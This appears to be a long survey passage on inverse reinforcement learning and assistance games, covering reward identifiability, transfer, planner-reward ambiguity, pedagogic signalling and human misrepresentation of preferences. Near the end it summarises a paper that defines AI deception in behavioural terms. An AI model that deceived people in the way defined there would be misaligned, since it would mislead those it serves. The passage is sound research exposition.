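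A person who never makes a mistake reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes does. Suppose walking is worth 10 to her, the bus 9 and a taxi nothing. She always walks, but she would do the same if the bus were worth nothing and the taxi 9. If roadworks close the footpath, an assistant that has only seen her walk cannot tell whether she would prefer the bus or the taxi. If her choices were noisy, with β = 1, she would take the bus on about 27% of days in the first case and the taxi equally often in the second. Optimal behaviour determines which actions are best, but Skalse and Abate prove that it does not in general determine the ranking of the rest, except in problems with a single state and two actions. Her behaviour can also fail to reveal some of the best actions. If two routes are equally good and she always takes the same one out of habit, the assistant cannot tell whether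 the other is just as good.

### Why a small change in the environment is enough

An assistant rarely uses what it has learned in exactly the environment where it learned it, because its own help changes that environment. If a robot drives the woman to work, she no longer risks a late bus, but her past choices may not show how she feels about being driven.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). They prove that if the transition function changes, even in a single state, the reward functions that fit the behaviour observed in the old environment include pairs whose distance in the new one is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next. Both results hold for noisy and optimal behaviour,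 whatever the observed policy.

A tiny change to the environment can do so much damage because the part of the reward that behaviour cannot reveal may be of any size. Its effects cancel exactly in the old environment but not quite in the new one, and if that part is large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything the assistant has learned.

The café example shows this for the discount factor. Let Φ at the café be 1,000, so that entering is worth 903 and leaving is worth −990. At γ = 0.9, the route through the café is worth 903 − 891 = 12, as before. At γ = 0.91, it is worth only 903 − 900.9 = 2.1, so the direct route, at 10, looks far better, even though the café route rises to 12.1 on her true rewards. In general, the error is the change in γ multiplied by Φ, so when Φ is larger, a smaller change in γ produces the same error.

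The bus shows it for the transition function. Suppose walking is worth 7 and she takes the bus, on average worth 8, more often than not. Three reward functions that fit equally well come apart when the bus becomes more punctual:

| Worth if on time | Worth if late | Bus on time 80% of the time | 81% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 7.85 | 6.5 |
| −16 | 104 | 8 | 6.8 | −4 |

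With the rewards in the last row, a single percentage point is enough to make walking the better choice.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right moves the walker directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. Steps in other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both make a step to the right worth 1 on average. Once the floor is dry, the first favours going right and the second going left.

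These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards that look strange, such as a value of 104 for a late bus. If the assistant knew that all the woman's rewards lay between −20 and 20, Φ at the café would have to lie between −10 and about 19. Raising γ to 0.91 would then leave the café route worth between 11.9 and 12.2 under every candidate, and the prediction would be safe. Skalse and Abate discuss assumptions of this sort, such as a preference for reward functions that are simple or zero almost everywhere, but leave most of the analysis to later work. The theorems therefore show that transfer succeeds only when an assumption about her preferences makes up for what her behaviour left open, not that transfer usually fails.

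### Ways to narrow the set

The most direct remedy is to watch her in more than one environment. Suppose her choice probabilities show that the bus is worth 1 more to her than walking when it is on time 80% of the time, and 2 more when it is on time 90% of the time. Let x and y stand for how much more an on-time bus and a late bus are worth to her than walking. Then

0.8x + 0.2y = 1 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 2,

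and the only solution is x = 3 and y = −7. This rules out the woman who hopes for a late bus. What remains unknown is the worth of walking itself, a constant that affects no choice between the three.

Cao and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, as Rawat and Rust report it, that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if their transition functions differ sufficiently. The result assumes noisy behaviour and rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the behaviour is optimal, the observer needs to see it in a far wider variety of environments, because each observation shows which action is best but not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016), in Armstrong and Mindermann's summary, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first comes from shifting or rescaling the reward, and it is harmless, though no experiment can remove it. An observer can resolve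 the second by seeing optimal policies in a whole class of environments covering all possible transitions, but nobody can arrange that for a real person. A person who is deliberately teaching can also choose actions that help the observer tell the candidate rewards apart, as far as the setting allows.

Economists usually can't change the environment they study, so they instead assume that the reward for one action in each state, the anchor, is known. With five states and two actions, this leaves five unknown rewards and five probabilities, so the observer can solve for the rewards exactly. A robot can use the same method because Kang proved that the two fields' choice models are equivalent. In the café example, if the step from the café to the office is known to be worth 10, Φ must be 0.

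Sometimes an anchor is easy to justify. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serial fiction who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. They set the payoff from giving up on a story at zero. But Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption is not harmless. A wrong anchor fits the observed behaviour as well as the right one, so the mistake can't be detected from the data until the environment changes.

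A third remedy, from machine learning, is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. This rules out most potential shaping, since the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) usually depends on where she goes next. Fu and colleagues (2018) proved that their method recovers the reward up to a constant if this assumption holds and each action has only one possible outcome. They tested it on a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. The ant failed completely with a reward from a method that did not separate preferences from the training environment, but learned a new way to crawl with a reward from theirs. The assumption suits people less well than it suits a machine that only has to get somewhere, since people often care about what they do as well as where they end up.

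Some questions also have the same answer under every candidate. If the direct route to the office became more pleasant by 3, it would be worth 13 against the café's 12, whatever the value of Φ. An observer can therefore predict, without knowing the woman's rewards, that she would change her route. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that identifies classes of such questions. This suggests that an assistant should check whether the choice among the remaining candidates affects the decision at hand before trying to find out which is right.

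### Beliefs as well as preferences

Everything so far assumes that the woman knows how her environment works. If she may be mistaken, the assistant has to separate her preferences from her beliefs about the transitions, because her behaviour depends on both.

Suppose a person usually walks, and her choice probabilities show that the bus has an expected value of 6 to her and walking 7. Perhaps an on-time bus is worth 7.5 to her and a late one nothing, and she rightly believes that the bus is on time 80% of the time. Or perhaps an on-time bus is worth 12, and she wrongly believes that it is on time only half the time. She behaves the same way in both cases. In the first, the assistant should leave her to walk. In the second, it should tell her that the bus is on time 80% of the time, which raises its expected value to 9.6.

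Rawat and Rust treat the rewards, beliefs and discount factor as one package that the observer tries to recover from behaviour, but behaviour alone does not determine it. Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from what happens in the world, leaving only the rewards to infer. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that, under this assumption and certain restrictions on the rewards, behaviour also identifies the discount factor.

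If the rewards are known, behaviour can instead be used to infer beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) did this with professional tennis players. They assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred from the direction of each serve what the players believed about their chances of winning with different strategies. They also had to restrict the form that the beliefs could take. Tennis suits this method unusually well because the server's goal is hardly in doubt. In a home, the assistant would have to either assume that the woman's beliefs are accurate or find some tasks in which her goal is as plain as a tennis player's. The first option is risky if the assistant is there partly to tell her things she does not know.

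### When the assistant does not know how she plans

False beliefs are only one way people depart from the standard models. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn about someone's preferences without assuming anything about how rational she is. Their argument has three premises.

A person's behaviour comes from a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a planner, which turns those preferences into actions and includes all her biases and blind spots. If p is the planner and R the reward function, her policy is π = p(R). We can give the observer every advantage by assuming that it knows her whole policy, meaning everything she would do in every possible situation. Further observation, in this environment or any other, would then add nothing.

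The second premise is that many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. In fact, any reward function at all is compatible with what she does, because there is always a planner that would turn it into her actual behaviour. Suppose she walks to the kitchen for coffee, now and then forgetting where she was going. The following accounts predict every one of her steps equally well:

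| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible but forgetful | Coffee is good | She wants coffee and sometimes makes mistakes |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational, and even her detours are deliberate |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly anti-rational |
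| Does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| The sensible but forgetful planner, reversed | Coffee is bad | She hates coffee and is hopeless at avoiding it |

A reversed planner treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. If the reward function is also negated, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same.

The assistant's actions depend heavily on which account it adopts. Under the second account, it would never correct a mistake, because she makes none. Under the last, it would keep her away from the coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy the assistant chooses, there is some reward function consistent with her behaviour under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

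The third premise is that preferring the simplest planner and reward function that fit her behaviour does not help to identify the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes both parts. Any such program also yields her policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three degenerate pairs, in the middle rows of the table, come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. The fully reversed pair is only a few symbols longer or shorter than the true one. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the degenerate pairs and hardly distinguishes the true reward function from its opposite.

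### How well the premises hold

Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function restricts very little, since the planner can be any rule. The first premise does restrict the evidence to what the person does, which includes what she says. She may tell the robot that she wants coffee, but the reversed planner predicts that she would say this even if she hated coffee. Asking her helps only if the robot already assumes something about how her words relate to her wishes.

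Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman named Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his manner that his hand is better. These explanations imply opposite reward functions, and looking inside Alice might help to distinguish them. If she were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided that the variable names mean what they seem to mean. For a human Alice, one would have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and establish what they stand for.

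The second premise is simple mathematics and hard to dispute. The only objection is that the strange pairs are too unlikely in advance to take seriously, which leads to the third premise.

That premise is less secure. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and all others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or negating both, be short to write, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Small differences in length could also matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every additional bit, so ten extra bits make a theory about a thousand times less probable. But ordinary programming languages don't favour the true pair in this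 way, since "choose the largest" is no shorter than "choose the smallest".

The claim that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of their planners would have to include the exact strength of the effect for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between people, and even for the same person depending on the order of the questions. Someone who knew every detail of a policy would still have to settle all these issues to decompose it in a way that people would accept.

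This is persuasive for borderline cases. But almost everyone would agree that the woman in the kitchen wants coffee, so establishing that may not take a great deal of information. The argument does not depend on the conjecture, however. Even if the true pair were as simple as any other, the reversed pair would be about equally simple, so simplicity could not settle what she wants.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting computing time as well as length does not rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would not solve the problem either, since one could divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each, spreading the complexity between planner and reward.

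### Assumptions that make inference possible

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. People face the same ambiguity as a robot, so they must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which preferences are plausible. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without further premises.

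The Boltzmann model makes an assumption of this kind by taking β to be positive. This rules out the reversed planner before any data arrive, but it also leads to wrong inferences about the preferences of people whose mistakes are systematic.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make a weaker assumption. They observe several people performing the same task imperfectly, and assume a known upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. Each person's behaviour rules out the reward functions under which that person would have exceeded their limit, so adding people can only shrink the set of candidates. Kim et al. prove that if the group's behaviour is varied enough, the set can shrink to the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. But a constant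 reward can never be ruled out, because nobody can fall short under it. If the limits are above zero, neither can an almost constant reward that slightly favours the opposite of what the people want. Further assumptions are needed to exclude these rewards, and the limits must be obtained separately.

Another approach is to learn the planner separately. If the assistant knows what someone wants in a few tasks, it can observe how her behaviour in them departs from the best course and use that pattern to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. The tennis study inferred beliefs in much the same way. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from tasks with known rewards, and also tried starting from a nearly rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner from known rewards avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which Skalse and Abate describe as applying when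 an algorithm learns the planner and the reward together from a single stream of data. However, it assumes that the rewards in the first set of tasks are known and that the same biases are at work in the second. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) propose that an assistant that knows a person's biases can use them as a source of information. Suppose a woman can have 10 now or X in two days, and the assistant considers every value of X from 0 to 80 equally likely. If she multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay, as she thinks she should, she waits whenever X is above 12.3. This happens 85% of the time, so her choice is easy to predict and gives the assistant only about 0.62 bits of information. If the assistant knows she is so impatient that she multiplies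 by 0.5 instead, she waits only when X is above 40. Both choices are then equally likely, and her choice gives a full bit. The advantage depends on the situation, though. If X could be at most 20, the impatient woman would never wait, and the assistant would learn nothing from her choice. The assistant must also know about the bias. If it assumed she was patient and she took the 10, it would conclude that X was worth less than 12.3 to her, when it might have been worth 39.

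## How far teaching and shared conventions remove the ambiguity

The limits in the previous section apply to a person who behaves as though no observer will act on her behavior. In a CIRL game, the person knows that the assistant is watching and wants to help. Two people who would behave identically alone may therefore behave differently in front of the assistant, because they want it to do different things. The assistant's task is also easier than recovering the whole reward function, because it only has to choose a helpful action.

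### Differences that matter to the assistant

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact condition for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R produces, and let g(R) be whatever the assistant needs to work out from R, such as its best action. The ambiguity does no harm if, for all reward functions R and R′,

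f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

In other words, every candidate that fits the data has to lead to the same action. Suppose a robot can bring a woman either tea or coffee. Her past choices may not show whether coffee is worth 1 or 10 more to her than tea, but the robot should bring coffee either way.

A robot that asks questions can save effort in the same way. A common method picks the question that should reveal the most about all the reward function's parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this can be wasteful, because many parameter values lead to the same behaviour. Their method doesn't try to distinguish between reward functions that are equivalent in some chosen sense, such as ranking all behaviours in the same order. It did better than the common method in a synthetic test, an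 assistive robotics task and a language task with real data.

Which differences matter depends on what the robot may have to do. If the coffee runs out and the robot could spend ten minutes fetching more, the difference between 1 and 10 may decide whether the trip is worth making. Within the game, the woman gains nothing by revealing a preference that cannot change what the robot does, so if the robot later moves to a different task, she may never have taught it what it needs to know.

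### A ceiling on what a literal assistant can learn

Lazarski and Fisac use a small building task to show what teaching can add. A woman and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and only she knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. She places the third block, and the robot sees where it goes before placing the fourth. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

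Suppose she wants the low shape, but the robot's belief in it is only 0.25. Her one good move is to put her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the low shape would then choose the side every time, while someone who wanted the tall shape would have two equally good moves and choose the side half the time. Bayes' rule gives

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

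The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started by putting her block on top, the robot would have assigned the tall shape a probability of 1 and finished it by adding a block at the side, so she gets the tall shape whatever she does.

The same thing can happen whenever all the best actions for the true goal are also among the best actions for the rival goal. Let b and b′ be the prior probabilities of the true goal and the rival, and let k and m be the numbers of best actions under each. After her best signal, a literal assistant's belief in the true goal cannot exceed

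mb / (mb + kb′).

Here k = 1 and m = 2, so the robot's belief is 0.4 if it assumes that the person is perfectly rational. Its belief is lower if it allows for mistakes, so 0.4 is a ceiling, and assuming that she is more rational cannot raise the belief to the 0.5 at which the robot would choose correctly. For these values of k and m, the ceiling is below 0.5 whenever the prior is below 1/3. In the earlier kitchen example, where k = 2 and m = 3, the literal assistant was at such a ceiling when the slice of bread left its belief in the sandwich at 0.6.

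The ceiling applies to a single step, so her goal may still be identifiable. If the robot watched her start two towers and put her block at the side both times, its belief would rise to 0.57. In the building task, however, it has to reply after seeing one block.

### How teaching breaks the ceiling

In Lazarski and Fisac's model, the human teacher imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes of its own, following the Boltzmann model. The calculation below uses β = 1 for this imagined robot and a prior of 0.25.

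If she wants the tall shape, putting her block on top will make the robot sure of her goal, and it will reply correctly with probability 0.88. Putting the block at the side will leave the robot in doubt, and that probability will be 0.60. The expected total is 1.76 for the top and 1.20 for the side, so she chooses the top, although both moves would be equally good if she were working alone. If she wants the low shape, the expected total is 0.80 for the side and −0.24 for the top, so she chooses the side.

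Each goal now has a move of its own. A pragmatic robot, which expects her to reason in this way, can infer from a block at the side that she wants the low shape. As her rationality grows without limit, its belief goes to 1 from any prior above zero. Before that limit, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give these beliefs in the low shape after she puts her block at the side:

| Her β | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
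| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 99.0% |

The pragmatic robot also builds the wrong shape at β = 1, but at β = 2 it is just confident enough to build the right one.

The result also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If that robot always took the action that looked best to it, it would build the tall shape whatever she did. She would then have no reason to prefer one move over the other under either goal, so her move would no longer signal her goal. If the robot's β were 10 instead of 1, her two moves would differ in value by only about 0.04. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a perfectly rational person would still act on so small an advantage, but a real person probably wouldn't notice it.

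This kind of teaching is fully effective under two conditions. Each goal must have a signal that it shares with no other goal, and the person's signal, followed by the right reply, must earn as much as she and the robot could have earned if it had known the goal from the start. The building task meets both conditions, since they can earn the full 2 points for either shape. One round of this reasoning is then enough to find an optimal pair of policies, because no pair can do better than one in which the robot knows the goal. The office example fails the second condition because the right signal can slightly reduce the person's reward. If two goals share their best signal, the robot can learn only that she wants one of the two, a case that Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work.

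They also argue that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control even if its model of her is inaccurate, because she can get either shape from it by choosing where to put her block. This is an advantage over the literal robot only if she knows how the pragmatic one will interpret her. If she wants the tall shape but puts a block at the side out of habit, she will get the low one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* analyses this risk.

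### Too few signals

A person with n actions can separate at most n classes of preference in one step, because the assistant sees only which action she took. In the office example, her three actions divide infinitely many values of θ into three intervals. This does very little harm there, since the assistant has only three options. She can send longer messages over several steps. With four actions, there are 64 possible three-step sequences, but she may get less done while sending a message.

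The shortage of signals becomes serious when the assistant has more useful replies than the person has signals. Suppose a patient has two buttons, and a robot can bring one of three trays. The patient has one of six equally likely wishes. Tray A satisfies wishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, tray B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and tray C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. With two buttons, the patient can choose between only two trays, so the patient and robot have to decide which two. Trays B and C together satisfy all six wishes, while tray A, which satisfies the most on its own, brings the total to only five when paired with either of the others.

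Three pairs of trays are easy to compare, but 20 buttons and 100 trays allow more than 10²⁰ combinations. Choosing the best combination is what computer scientists call the maximum coverage problem, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove the 63% limit, described earlier, on efficient algorithms. They show how to turn any coverage problem into an assistance game in which her actions serve only as signals. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best result in every such game would do the same for maximum coverage, and Feige proved in 1998 that this is NP-hard.

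The fraction comes from the simple method of always adding the most useful tray next. With k buttons, each new tray closes at least 1/k of the gap between the number of wishes satisfied so far and the best possible number. After k trays, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%. In the example with two buttons, the method is guaranteed at least 75% of the best result and reaches 83%.

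### When the assistant can do what she cannot

Assistants are often useful because they can do things that a person can't, but the person's behaviour may not show whether she would want those things done. Suppose a woman can carry only two items home from the shop, and she takes two litres of milk instead of two loaves of bread. Every litre might be worth 2 to her and every loaf 1. Or the first four litres might be worth 2 each and the rest nothing, because they would go off, while every loaf is still worth 1 because she can freeze any number of them. She would choose the milk in both cases. A robot with a van that can bring either fifty litres or fifty loaves should bring the milk in the first case (worth 100 instead of 50) and the bread in the second (worth 50 instead of 8).

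Reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well may recommend different assistance. This is an inference from the transfer results rather than a theorem about CIRL, because Skalse and Abate consider a single decision-maker whose environment changes. But a helper with new abilities changes the environment in a similar way, by allowing outcomes that she could never have brought about herself. Teaching can help, because she may choose her signal with the van in mind. She then has to know what the van can carry and have a signal for "milk, but not fifty litres".

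Restricting Θ makes the problem less severe. If every candidate in Θ gives each item a fixed worth, as in the office example, two litres of milk are enough to show that fifty litres are better than fifty loaves. Fu and colleagues' assumption that rewards depend only on the state can also help, and the method in *f-IRL* (2020) uses it without having to learn the potential Φ separately.

Restricting the possible rewards does not always reduce the ambiguity. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several common restrictions, such as rewards that are linear in features of the state or that ignore the next state, and concludes that they do not change the problem in any significant way. One exception is a class in which only a single transition earns a reward, because the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are best. Any restriction can also mislead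 if it excludes the true reward. For example, a robot that assumes each item has a fixed value, however many there already are, will confidently buy more milk than anyone can drink before it spoils.

Gathering different evidence may be safer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose which environments, from a fixed set, it will watch the expert in. The aim is to use as few demonstrations as possible to find a reward function that transfers to new environments. In the milk example, the robot might watch her shop on a day when she has borrowed a car.

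### Choosing between equally good codes

Even with enough signals, the person and the robot have to agree on what each one means. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to make a robot pick up a blue or a red object. It seems natural for the blue button to mean the blue object, but the opposite code works equally well if both of them use it. With n signals and n meanings there are n! possible codes, or 24 for four buttons and more than 3.6 million for ten. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later work.

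People often solve such problems by settling on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots should account for this habit. In the building task, ordinary behaviour provides the focal point. A person working alone would put a block on top only if she wanted the tall shape, so that move is a natural signal for the tall shape.

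Sometimes ordinary behaviour offers no such hint. In the earlier lava example, a literal robot would learn nothing from any of the person's routes, so a person trying to teach it would have no reason to prefer one route, and a pragmatic robot would learn nothing either. Adding more levels of reasoning doesn't produce a code, so the person and robot need to agree on one in advance or develop one through practice.

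### Learning a code through practice

The learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that two players can develop a code through practice. In each round of their repeated game, the assistant replies to the person's action without seeing her current wish θ, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The measure of success is assistance regret, which after T rounds is

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ rₜ.

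The sums run over the rounds, rₜ is the reward the two players earned in round t, and the maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies, chosen with hindsight. The factor α is 1 − 1/e because the coverage problem rules out an efficient guarantee for anything higher. For example, if the best fixed pair would have earned 9,000 in 10,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 5,689, so two players with no regret by this measure may still earn much less than that pair would have.

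The person's algorithm uses her past wishes to work out a good plan for both players, and she follows her half of it. The assistant does not know its half, so it runs a separate learning process for each of her actions, trying out replies and gradually favouring those that earn the most. In the button example, it would learn that bringing the red object after a press of the blue button earns nothing. Her algorithm changes the plan only rarely, and the assistant uses a learning method that adapts quickly when the plan changes.

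Without a prior agreement, the total shortfall grows at the T^(3/4) rate given earlier, so the average shortfall per round falls to 0.01 after 100 million rounds, ignoring constants. With an agreement, the rate is √T and the average reaches 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether the players could reach this rate without a prior agreement.

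The agreement consists of a random string of her actions that announces a change of plan and a codebook that assigns a sequence of actions to every policy the assistant might follow. If she and the assistant each have four possible actions and interact for 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 14 actions, and another four identify one of the assistant's 256 policies. The probability that she produces the announcement by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.

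Without the codebook, the bound multiplies T^(3/4) by a factor that depends on the number of actions. If each player has four actions, this factor is 16, and the bound is larger than T until the players have completed 65,536 rounds, even without the logarithmic terms. The players can't lose more than 1 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing before then. They might learn much faster, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a household robot would learn its owner's code within a reasonable time.

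A more basic limitation is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the original CIRL game does not allow. Without seeing the reward, an assistant that had mixed up the two buttons could not discover its mistake, because its owner's presses would look the same under either code. A real robot would have to infer the reward from a signal such as a smile or a rating, whose meaning it and its owner would also have to share.

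The guarantees also require that the person's wishes do not depend on what has happened in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail without this assumption. Suppose there are three possible wishes, the person has only two actions, and the players earn a point only when the assistant guesses her wish. In every round, an adversary who knows how the two have been playing can choose a wish that the assistant will guess with probability at most 1/2. Some fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have been right at least 2/3 of the time, so the players average at least 1/6 of a point per round less than that code, however long they practise. Real wishes also respond to what an assistant does, though usually no adversary sets them. For example, someone whose robot has brought her soup three days in a row may want something else on the fourth.

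## Miscommunication and misrepresentation told apart

A robot may bring its owner the red object when she wanted the blue one because it mixed up the meanings of her two buttons, or because she pressed the wrong button on purpose to fool it. Either way, the robot has a false belief about her wishes, but the remedies differ. An owner who wants the robot to understand her will gladly learn how it interprets the buttons, but one who wants to fool it can use the same information to do so more effectively.

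### Two definitions and some hard cases

A signal is sincere if the person does not choose it to create a false belief. Miscommunication happens when a sincere signal leads the assistant to a wrong belief about her preferences because she and the assistant understand the signal differently or do not share the facts behind it.

An assistant can interpret a signal correctly and still guess badly. Suppose a phrase means one thing three times out of four, and the assistant knows this. It will act on the unintended meaning a quarter of the time, but only because the phrase is ambiguous. Here, a belief is wrong if it differs from the one an assistant would reach by Bayes' rule if it knew how the person actually uses the signal and what she knows when she sends it.

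Misrepresentation is a signal that the sender chooses to give the assistant a false belief, because she would gain from that belief. The definition depends on her reason for choosing the signal, so it is still misrepresentation even if the assistant isn't deceived.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes between lies, deception and bluffs. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Deception is a message or action that the speaker expects to leave the listener with beliefs further from the truth than an available alternative would. A bluff is a deception meant to benefit the speaker, which makes it the closest of the three to misrepresentation.

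A person can deceive a robot about her preferences without lying. A woman who shares a cleaning robot with a flatmate may tell it, truthfully, that dust makes her sneeze. If she hardly minds sneezing and mentions it only to get her room cleaned first, she is misrepresenting her preferences. By contrast, the person in the office example makes one of each item to teach the assistant. She would not do this if she were working alone, but it makes the assistant's belief about her preferences more accurate.

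*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in terms of behaviour. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if she intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the proposition, and she does not believe it herself. The receiver counts as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. This definition of belief is convenient for assistants that deal in probabilities. An assistant that is 80% sure its owner wants some files gone, and therefore deletes them, counts as believing that she wants them gone. Unlike misrepresentation as defined above, deception in this sense requires that the receiver actually be misled.

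A useful test in borderline cases is whether the person would want to correct the assistant's belief about her preferences if she could see it. A sincere person would, at least if the mistake mattered to her, while someone who misrepresented her preferences would prefer to leave it uncorrected.

### Why a shared reward removes the motive

The argument that nobody in a CIRL game has a reason to mislead the assistant has three premises: the person receives the same reward as the assistant, she chooses her signals to maximise that reward, and a signal that makes the assistant less useful lowers it.

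Suppose the assistant takes whichever action is best according to its belief. If it knows θ, it takes the action with the highest reward under θ. If the human gives it a false belief, it may take a different action, but that action can't have a higher reward under θ. The human may still choose a vague signal because a clear one takes more effort, but then the benefit comes from the saved effort, not from the assistant's mistake.

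The third premise is that the assistant acts well when its beliefs are true. Suppose a coffee machine brews every cup one step weaker than the assistant intends. A woman who likes strength 3 tells the assistant that she likes strength 4, and gets the coffee she wants. This is misrepresentation, because she deliberately gave the assistant a false belief about her preferences. She benefited from doing so even though she and the assistant share exactly the same reward. The false belief does no harm until someone repairs the machine or the assistant orders her coffee in a café, where it would be too strong.

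### Several people with different aims

The assumption of a shared reward fails when an assistant serves people who want different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this case to later work. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people, then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about her own reward, so she may gain by misrepresenting it.

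A common method of learning from several people makes misrepresentation easy. The robot pools everyone's demonstrations, treats them as the work of a single noisily rational person, and looks for behaviour whose features match the average. Suppose two flatmates each set the thermostat for a trial week, after which the robot takes over. He likes 18 degrees and sets 18. She likes 22, but if she sets 22, the robot will settle on 20. If she sets 26 instead, the average is 22, as she wants. In general, with N people, her best demonstration is the one closest to N times her preferred result minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find this demonstration efficiently, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent misrepresentation.

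If he notices what she is doing, his best reply is to set 10 degrees, since the average of 10 and 26 is 18. A robot that took both settings at face value would then believe it was serving two people with extreme tastes.

Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting leaves only unattractive ways to rule out this kind of strategy entirely. For everyone to have a way of behaving that is best whatever the others do, the robot must let one person decide, consider only two outcomes, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. The theorem does not imply that people always gain by misrepresenting their preferences. An earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) simulated two people on a small grid, one of whom liked two features of the squares. Her best demonstration was honest when the other person liked one of the same features, but not when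 he liked only a third feature, to which she was indifferent.

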